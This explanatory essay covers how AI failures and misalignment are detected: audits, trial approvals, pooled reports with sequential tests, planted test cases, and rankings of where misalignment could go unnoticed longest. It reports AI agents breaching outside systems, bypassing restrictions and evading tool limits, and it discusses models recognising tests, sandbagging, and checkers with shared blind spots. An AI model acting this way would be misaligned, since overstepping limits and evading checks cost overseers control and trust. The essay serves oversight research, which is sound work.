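In lending, the borrower shares the risk, because defaulting leaves them with debts and a damaged credit record. Chien and colleagues point out that people may take a loan offer as a sign that they can afford it. They also tested a version that favours applicants with the lowest predicted chance of repaying, because a model is otherwise least likely to learn about them. This puts most of the risk on the people most likely to be harmed.

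A lender can reduce the harm in several ways. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) limits how far below the usual cutoff the lender approves people and how often it does so. The lender learns nothing about people far below the cutoff, just as the South African trial revealed nothing about the 705 clear refusals. The lender can also keep approving everyone it would normally approve. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) notes that randomly refusing people who are predicted to repay may seem wasteful.

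A lender can also tell refused applicants what to change and approve those who do it. In Chien and colleagues' main simulation, this advice combined with random approvals brought the neglected group's approval rate to 53%. But the simulation assumed that everyone followed the advice and that the changes made them more likely to repay. If applicants can raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay, the lender mostly learns who is good at raising scores.

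The South African borrowers were better off on average, even at an annual interest rate of 200%. Six to twelve months later, the marginal applicants chosen for approval were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job than the other marginal applicants, and 6 points less likely to report hunger at home. Those chosen may also have been more stressed, and nobody had told the applicants that chance played a part in the decision.

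Small trial loans near the cutoff therefore seem defensible, especially if the lender explains the trial and absorbs the loss when a borrower can't repay. Randomizing bail decisions is much harder to justify. If a court releases defendants by lottery, the public bears the risk that one of them attacks someone. Two defendants with identical files might also get different decisions, which Chien and colleagues say may violate the US Constitution's guarantee of equal treatment. Randomly jailing people whom a judge would have released would be even worse.

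Courts can create feedback without randomising who is released. Defendants' freedom already depends partly on which judge they happen to get, so researchers can compare strict and lenient judges. In an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai, James Greiner and their colleagues randomised whether the judge saw a defendant's risk score, and left the decision to the judge. This tests whether the score changes decisions, but it can't show what the detained defendants would have done if released.

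### Pooled reports

Audits and trial approvals need the operator's files or its consent. Members of the public can start a pooled reporting system without either. Dai and colleagues call this "aggregated individual reporting" and say it has three parts:

1. People affected by a particular system report specific experiences with it.
2. Whoever runs the scheme combines the reports over time to work out how the system behaves.
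3. Certain findings lead to action, such as withdrawing an update, warning users or going to court.

Many complaint systems collect individual reports but make little use of the patterns across them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) passes each consumer complaint to the company concerned, which has to respond. Academics have found worrying patterns by analysing the complaints together, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted. By contrast, analysts at VAERS, the US vaccine database, look for side effects that people report unusually often, rather than trying to resolve each report.

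It also matters who runs the scheme. A company that collects reports about its own product has the most data and can fix the fault, but it can ignore or hide the findings. Outsiders can go to the press or court, but they often run out of money, and they can't make the company change anything. In 2020 and 2021 the nonprofit Mozilla collected reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately to blame, and that people who didn't speak English were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its software as a result.

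### When one group sends too many reports

Pooling individual reports can reveal unfair treatment even if no single person could have known about it. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) presents a test that compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the people who use the system or are subject to its decisions.

Suppose 100,000 people use a system, and 10,000 of them (10%) are over 70. The system harms 5,000 users, and the scheme receives 1,000 reports, or 20 for every 100 harms. People over 70 sent 175 of these reports (17.5%), which is 1.75 times their share of users. They might report harm more readily than others. But if they send at most 25% more reports per harm than the average user, or 25 for every 100 harms, their 175 reports represent at least 700 harms. That is at least 7% of people over 70, compared with 5% of all users,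 so their risk is at least 1.4 times the average.

In practice nobody knows the number of harms, but it cancels out:

relative risk = (share of reports ÷ share of users) ÷ (group's reports per harm ÷ average reports per harm)

With the figures above, this gives 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4. The result depends heavily on the assumption about reporting. If the over-70s sent 75% more reports per harm, their risk would be no higher than anyone else's. If a system harmed them twice as often but they reported half as readily, they would send exactly 10% of the reports, and the test would not detect the extra harm.

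### Checking the reports every day

An administrator who wants to catch a problem early will check the reports repeatedly, and each check adds to the risk of a false alarm. With a conventional 5% significance test applied at ten evenly spaced points as the data accumulate, the overall risk is about 19%, and it approaches 100% if the checks continue indefinitely.

A sequential test keeps the total risk below a fixed limit however often the analyst looks. One of the versions that Dai, Gradu and colleagues tried works like a series of bets. The analyst starts with an imaginary dollar and bets that each new report will come from the group in question. Each report multiplies the money by:

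1 + λ(*x* − *c*)

Here *x* is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, *c* is the highest acceptable share of reports from the group, and λ is the size of the bet, from 0 to 1. With *c* at 17.5% and λ at 1, a report from someone over 70 multiplies the money by 1.825, and any other report multiplies it by 0.825. If the over-70s send 17.5% of the reports, the average multiplier is 1, so the analyst can't expect to gain.

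The chance that the money ever reaches $10 is then at most one in ten, so an analyst who raises the alarm at that point runs at most a 10% risk of a false alarm, even after years of daily checks. With 29 groups to watch, the alarm threshold for each rises to $290.

Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2022) report in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* that the US Food and Drug Administration often uses another sequential test to monitor the safety of medical products. They warn that sequential tests do not correct for bias in the data, and that more data only make a biased answer look more certain.

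To measure bias in vaccine safety studies, researchers checked whether the 2009 swine flu vaccine appeared to cause any of 93 conditions that it was not believed to cause, such as a bruised toe. One common study design often suggested that it did. Correcting for this bias made more difference than correcting for repeated looks at the data. An AI reporting scheme could also ask about problems the system can't have caused, to see which groups report more problems of every kind.

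### Results for vaccines and mortgages

Dai, Gradu and colleagues replayed the VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination in 2021. They set the alarm to go off when a group's share of the reports was more than twice its share of vaccinated people. The betting test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Published studies confirmed the risk to young men later. But the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis, while an analyst in early 2021 would first have needed some reason to suspect it.

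For mortgages, they had to simulate the reports. They used 2019 applications that three of the largest US lenders had refused, and divided the applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. The table shows the average number of reports the betting test needed before its first alarm.

| Alarm when a group's share of reports exceeds its share of applicants by a factor of | People with healthier finances report more | Everyone who was refused reports | People with worse finances report more |
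|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 | 519 | 403 |
| 1.4 | 1,542 | 1,073 | 718 |
| 1.8 | 16,425 | 9,977 | 4,629 |

On average, the groups it identified first had suffered such refusals 1.65 to 1.98 times as often as applicants in general. In one setting, a faster but less rigorous test flagged groups after 271 reports, but their risk was only 5% above average.

These numbers are encouraging, but real applicants would probably report far less often than the simulated ones. Doctors, for example, commented on fewer than 1% of the appointments recorded by their AI scribe. If 1% of refused applicants sent a report, it would take about 52,000 refusals to collect 519 reports. Pooled reports could also fill the gap in public data on credit cards and personal loans, but the test requires each group's share of applicants, and lenders generally can't record the race of people applying for these products.

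### Planted test cases and outside tests

A planted test case is an invented case that a tester mixes in with real ones. Airports use them to test security staff. Software adds a picture of a gun or a knife to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices. A hospital could test an AI tool the same way by adding old scans with a confirmed diagnosis to its queue.

Planting test cases works well when real cases are rare but serious. Suppose one post in 1,000 on a platform is a threat, and the moderation software misses 10% of threats. One post in 10,000 is then a missed threat, so a random audit would need to cover about 30,000 posts to have a 95% chance of including one. A tester who planted 29 threats would have the same chance of seeing the software miss one. Planted cases need careful handling, since an invented threat could frighten a real user or prompt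 a police response.

Outsiders can test a system without the operator's help if it is open to the public. Researchers did this when they requested loan quotes from Upstart for invented graduates of different universities, and when they asked chatbots about voting rules. Such tests can show that a lender treats similar people differently, but not that it refused someone who would have repaid, because invented applicants don't take out loans.

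Testers also find only the kinds of failure they think to look for. Companies widen the search by paying outsiders who report faults (bug bounties) or by asking them to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming). Dai and colleagues note that bug bounties usually deal with one fault at a time, and that red-teaming often takes place before release, with a selected group.

The biggest weakness of a test is that its subject may recognise it. Volkswagen's diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015 had software that detected official emissions tests, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the difference by measuring emissions during ordinary driving.

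An operator can also spot the testers. Uber used a program called Greyball to identify city inspectors who posed as passengers, and showed them a fake version of its app. Uber was doing this in Portland, Oregon, by 2014, but the public learned of it only in 2017.

AI models can often recognise tests without being programmed to, as they did with the undisguised checks for bias in lending. Testers can make the tests harder to recognise by using real past cases and submitting them through ordinary accounts. They can also compare the results with a random audit of real cases. If a system fails 2 of 1,000 planted cases and 20 of 1,000 similar real ones, it may be recognising the tests, although the planted cases may also have been easier.

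### Choosing between the methods

| | Random audits and trial approvals | Pooled reports | Planted cases and outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must cooperate? | The operator, unless a regulator can demand its files | Many of the people affected | The operator for planted cases, but nobody if the system is open to the public |
| Can they detect failures that no victim can see? | Yes, if a reviewer can recognise the error or a trial approval reveals it | Partly, since people need to notice a bad result but not that it was unfair | Yes, if testers think of them |
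| What do they miss? | Very rare faults | Faults that people don't report | Faults that disappear during a test |
| Are they in routine use in 2026? | Audits are, at SNAP and Meta for example, but the known trial approvals were experiments | For vaccines, but Dai and colleagues knew of no public scheme for AI in mainstream use in June | At airports, while the outside tests of lenders and chatbots were separate studies |

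The methods are more useful together. Auditors can use pooled reports to choose which group to sample, then audit the same cases to estimate how many failures people didn't report. That estimate would replace the assumption about reporting rates, which is the weakest part of the over-representation test.

Operators have little reason to pay for any of this when the errors harm only other people. Even in SNAP, where states must check both payments and refusals, the federal government penalises states for paying the wrong amount too often, but not for wrongly turning people away.

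## Where could misalignment persist undetected longest?

Audits, pooled reports and planted test cases all depend on somebody recognising a failure. Misalignment could therefore go undetected longest where the results take decades to arrive, where outsiders can't look, or where the system behaves well only while someone is watching.

### Trial and error needs visible errors

Engineers usually improve a product by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and changing it. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, argues that if this process works for AI, people will probably avoid a catastrophe, because they can fix the problems they see. He concludes that safety researchers should concentrate on situations where it doesn't work.

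Two such situations were already well known. An AI system might become far more capable so suddenly that nobody gets a second attempt, or it might behave well to deceive its testers. Wentworth thinks more ordinary causes are at least as likely. He imagines a software executive who pays programmers a bonus when fewer error messages appear on a dashboard. The programmers soon learn to stop the software from reporting errors, and the dashboard improves while customers have as much trouble as before.

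Wentworth sees the same flaw in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. RLHF removes faults that the raters notice, but it also rewards answers whose faults they overlook. This can happen even if the model is neither clever nor trying to deceive anyone.

Suppose a model has 100 faults and raters can see 80 of them. Training removes 60 of the visible faults and disguises another 10. The model now has 40 faults, so it is better overall, but the number that raters can't see has risen from 20 to 30.

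People may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator and gets one that works perfectly. They publish the design without asking whether it could easily be turned into a bomb, and testing the generator wouldn't have prompted them to ask.

His historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but harmed people's brains over decades. A short laboratory test would have missed this harm. For much of the century that leaded petrol was in use, people lacked good measurements of the harm, but they also ignored a warning, so the example fits his argument only partly. Several workers died while making the additive in 1924, and the following year public-health scientists warned that exhaust fumes might slowly poison the public. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021.

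### When the measure improves and the rest decays

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how a society could go wrong without any single disaster. An AI system can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying different messages and seeing which ones work. It can't learn in the same way to help Bob decide whether he should vote for her, because no quick measurement shows whether it succeeded.

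Police could likewise use AI to reduce reported crime without preventing crime, and advisers could use it to increase their clients' wealth on paper without giving them more control over real resources. People already favour goals that are easy to measure. Christiano expects AI to widen the gap between progress on these goals and progress on those that are harder to measure, because it can search through a huge number of strategies for improving a measurement.

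At first, people would notice when a proxy had gone wrong and replace it. Christiano worries that the system would eventually become too complex for them to do this unaided, and they would rely on AI systems that also pursued measurable goals to make the repairs. In his example, law enforcement reduces complaints by hiding its failures and suppressing the people who complain. A system that tried to minimise complaints could therefore suppress the feedback that would have exposed its misbehaviour.

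Christiano also describes a faster failure, in which training produces systems that seek influence for themselves and eventually cause a sudden breakdown. That breakdown would be visible, whereas in the slow failure there might never be a moment when most people agreed that something had gone wrong.

### Objections to the argument

One objection is that feedback is a matter of degree. Fields differ in how soon people discover mistakes, how clear the evidence is and how many attempts people get before a mistake becomes irreversible. Training on people's ratings might remove enough faults to make an AI system safe, even if the training disguised others.

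Harms (2025), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, considers whether a very careful team could start with a somewhat obedient AI system and gradually make it fully corrigible, meaning it would reliably accept correction and shutdown. He agrees with Wentworth that the attempt would probably fail, but doesn't think anyone can know this. He guesses that a jump in capability has a 25% chance of ruining the attempt, deception a 50% chance, and confusion about the goal a 70% chance. If these risks are independent, the chance of success is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%.

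These are rough guesses, but they show why partial improvements in detection matter. If better checks halved the risk from deception, the chance of success would rise to about 17%.

Another objection is that researchers can often make a hidden problem testable. Harms compares this to finding out whether a student understands algebra. A teacher can't see understanding directly but can set harder questions, leave the room and ask for an explanation. Each success is some evidence of understanding. Wentworth replied that people who try to measure something elusive usually end up measuring something else. A model trained to look honest might find it easier to write a convincing account of examining its own motives than to examine them.

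Harms pointed out that researchers can also run crude checks for deception inside a model. Wentworth accepted that market feedback can work when a fair share of customers can recognise problems. That matches what happened with chatbots, where users quickly caught absurd flattery but hardly ever caught wrong voting deadlines. Some errors that seem invisible are only expensive to measure. A lender can learn about its wrongful refusals by approving a few applicants at random, but nobody can find out today how a pension reform will turn out by 2056.

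A further objection is that people have corrected bad proxies many times. In the early 1950s the mathematician George Dantzig used a computer to plan his own diet, but he didn't follow the plan, which included 500 gallons of vinegar. Companies that pursue the wrong measure can lose customers or lawsuits, and governments can lose elections.

Dantzig could see at a glance that his plan was absurd, but the health-risk score that used cost as a proxy for need looked sensible for years. Researchers exposed the flaw only because they also had the patients' diagnoses. These precedents are reassuring as long as people keep some independent source of information. Christiano worries about a future in which AI systems also produce most of that information.

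The slow failure is less likely if Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. They see institutions as a source of stability that also needs serious reform, and they treat alignment as one of many defences and resilience as the most neglected. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

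Resilience helps against hidden misalignment because it can limit the damage from a fault nobody has found. A hospital that can work without its software is safer whether or not the software is misaligned. Slow adoption helps less by itself. The Post Office had more than a decade to discover that its Horizon software was producing false shortfalls, and for much of that time it prosecuted people over them.

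Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers written by AI agents, which is evidence that experts can still recognise poor work. But the reviewers had to read the papers to do so, and misalignment would also be hardest to find in work that no simple test can check.

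### What AI companies disclosed in 2026

AI companies can record everything their AI agents do, so they should find it easier than most organisations to detect misbehaviour in their own systems. Even so, several incidents in 2026 took months to reach someone who could respond.

| Incident | When it happened | When the news arrived | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal | June | The Australian government learned of it in September | About 3 months |
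| Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders | July | Anthropic found and reported it about two months later | About 2 months |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to a real organisation's computers during a test | January | Anthropic found it in August | About 7 months |

The Medicare delay is measured to when the government learned of the incident, and OpenAI may have known earlier. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The police site had marked Claude's tip as spam, so the tip probably did little harm, but Philadelphia's police also called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October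 2026).

Anthropic's first search for intrusions missed the one in January. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. It found three intrusions and announced them on 30 July. An AI agent helping with the search had overlooked a set of transcripts that also involved internet access.

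Anthropic noticed the omission in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems, and then found the fourth intrusion. After that, it searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to security. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

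These delays are probably shorter than those for subtler misbehaviour. Each of the three actions in the table reached a computer outside the company and left a record that somebody could recognise as wrong. An agent that gave slightly worse advice than it could have would leave no such record.

Even when the records are available, people can disagree about the cause. Anthropic's testing partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, and later backed away from that explanation. By 31 August, Anthropic blamed poor operational security and also two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit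 of a narrow task (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

A separate test is evidence that misconfiguration was not the whole explanation. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on and asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had switched off the security safeguards that come with Anthropic's generally available models, so the rate doesn't describe ordinary use.

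Anthropic later looked for milder misbehaviour too. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, or bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. In others, it used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world effects.

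### How far a company can rule misalignment out

A company that finds a few incidents still doesn't know how many it has missed. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues) estimated a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's deployed models would contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned actions. Anthropic again called the risk low in August 2026.

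METR's reviewers agreed with that conclusion as a best guess, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

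If confidence in a model rests mainly on its limited ability, a more capable model with the same hidden fault would be more dangerous and no easier to detect. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found in November that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but that they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

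Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests.

Outsiders have gained better access during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally. The October review relied on Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it removed nothing. According to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), six METR staff have had almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk team since 15 October, and the company can't veto their published risk analysis.

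### Systems that behave differently when checked

Better access may not be enough if a system changes its behaviour when it expects a check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is harder to find than expected.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two models not to act covertly, for example by withholding information or deliberately doing badly. Covert behaviour became much rarer in tests, but the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. The models acted covertly less often when the researchers increased this awareness and more often when they reduced it. Some of the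 apparent improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the tests.

A system that recognises tests can be much harder to catch misbehaving. If a system misbehaves in 1% of cases, testing 299 random cases gives a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. But if it recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those, only about 30 of the 299 tests are informative, and the chance falls to 26%. The tester would need almost 3,000 tests to get back to 95%, and no number would be enough if the system recognised every test.

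Random audits of real cases partly avoid this problem because the auditor can choose the cases after the system has acted, so the system can't tell which ones to handle carefully. This works only if the records are complete and the auditor can recognise the misbehaviour in them. A system that behaves well whenever an audit is possible may still misbehave where it knows nobody keeps records.

Harms suggests creating situations where a model seems to be unobserved. A sceptic in his imagined dialogue answers that this would only make the model suspicious of everything. Expecting a test can also make a model less careful. In Anthropic's four security incidents, Claude had been told it was in a simulation, and it broke into real computers. A model that treats real situations as exercises could do harm it would otherwise avoid.

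### AI checkers that share a blind spot

Companies increasingly rely on AI to check AI because there is too much for people to read. At ten minutes each, the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's software flagged would take one person about 770 years of full-time work to review. Claude could review them all, but it was checking other Claude models and might have overlooked the same things they did.

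A second checker helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two checkers each miss 10 of 100 faults. If their mistakes are independent, about one fault will escape both. If eight of the faults they miss are the same, those eight will escape both, and a third checker with the same blind spots won't find any of them.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that they often made the same mistakes. In one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked a wrong answer at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, but so did the most accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Using a competitor's model to check an AI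 system may therefore help less than one would hope.

A second checker is also no help in finding missed errors if it reviews only what the first checker flagged. In Fox and colleagues' audit of AI scribes, Claude Opus 5 proposed every suspected error, and a model from another company could only confirm or reject each one.

To find out how much two checkers overlap in what they miss, a tester can plant known faults and count how many both miss. People still have to invent some of these faults, because a set written entirely by an AI system may omit the kinds that every checker misses.

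Shared blind spots become more serious if a company keeps retraining a model until the checker detects no faults. The remaining faults are then the ones the checker can't detect, as on the software executive's dashboard.

### Five settings compared

Misalignment is easier to discover when its outcome is visible, arrives soon, and can be traced to the AI system, when a victim can complain, and when outsiders can examine what happened. The settings below are ordered by how long misalignment could probably go undetected, starting with the longest.

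| Setting | Visible outcome | Short delay | Clear attribution | Victim able to complain | Outside access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret government use | Sometimes, but only to officials | Varies | Only from secret files | Rarely | Almost none |
| Long-range policy advice | Eventually | No, often decades | No, results have many causes | Not about the advice itself | Good if the advice is published |
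| AI doing research inside AI companies | Partly, but deliberately weak work may look normal | For single experiments, but not for flaws passed to later models | Usually, from the logs | Only if an agent affects outsiders | Limited, but growing |
| Screening of job or loan applicants | For people accepted, but not for those refused | A refusal is immediate, but its error may never show | Seldom | Yes, but without other people's results | Some, through test applications and lawsuits |
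| Personal advice and companionship | For absurd answers, but not for slow harm | Days for an obvious fault, possibly years for dependence | Partly | Yes | Good, since anyone can test the product |

Misalignment could persist undetected longest in secret government use, because secrecy blocks most of the remedies. Journalists can't investigate a system they haven't heard of, and people can't pool reports about it. A human error on the US no-fly list shows how long a mistake can go undiscovered. In November 2004 an FBI agent filled in a form incorrectly and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a doctoral student at Stanford, on the list. Officials stopped her from boarding a flight two months later, so she knew something was wrong. But the agent discovered his mistake only when her lawyers questioned him in September 2013, according to the federal court's ruling in *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security*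 (2014).

That is one case, so the ranking is based mainly on reasoning. A system that secretly scored people without stopping them at an airport would give them even less evidence. Some secret uses produce quick results, such as a raid on the wrong house, and inspectors with security clearance could audit the others. If a government used AI secretly for long-range planning, nearly all the features that help reveal misbehavior would be missing.

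Long-range policy advice ranks second because, even with full access, people may have to wait decades for the outcome and can't observe what would have happened under another policy. But outsiders can sometimes find an error in the reasoning before the outcome is known. *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, linked high public debt to much lower growth, and politicians cited it in support of spending cuts. In 2013 a graduate student, Thomas Herndon, obtained the paper's spreadsheet and found that a formula had left out five countries.

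When an AI system advises a government, it may not produce a spreadsheet that outsiders can check. If outsiders have access to the same model, they could still ask it thousands of matched questions and look for a consistent bias. There is good evidence that long-term forecasts are hard to learn from, but the claim that misaligned advice would go undetected for decades is an inference.

Research inside AI companies is the most debatable case. The lags of two to seven months are evidence, but they come from agents whose actions reached other people's computers. A misaligned agent could instead deliberately do mediocre work, which researchers call sandbagging. For example, it could find ten weaknesses in a safety method and report only eight, and its employer might not suspect that any were missing. Logs, internal experts and evaluators such as METR should speed up detection, but nobody knows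 by how much.

Applicant screening would rank above AI research if recorded delays were the only criterion. Earnest may have used college default rates for about a decade before its settlement with the Massachusetts attorney general. Screening ranks lower because outsiders can test a screening tool by sending matched applications without the operator's permission, but they can't rerun an AI company's research. A screening tool also has a narrower task and fewer opportunities to hide what it is doing.

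Shared errors could change that order. Employers and lenders sometimes learn about the people they refused from how those people did elsewhere. If most employers used models with the same blind spot, a good applicant might be refused everywhere, and nobody would see them succeed.

The evidence is best for personal advice and companionship. Users made OpenAI withdraw its sycophantic model within days, and public forum posts could have revealed the growth in emotional use within about six months. Because users often prefer flattery, a chatbot that slowly made them dependent might draw few complaints for years. But researchers can study users and test the product without waiting for complaints.

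The longest-lasting fault isn't necessarily the most harmful. An employer can end a screening tool's bias by replacing the tool, but a misaligned research agent might help train its own replacement and pass on its fault. Anthropic took seven months to find the January intrusion, which is long enough for a company to train another model.
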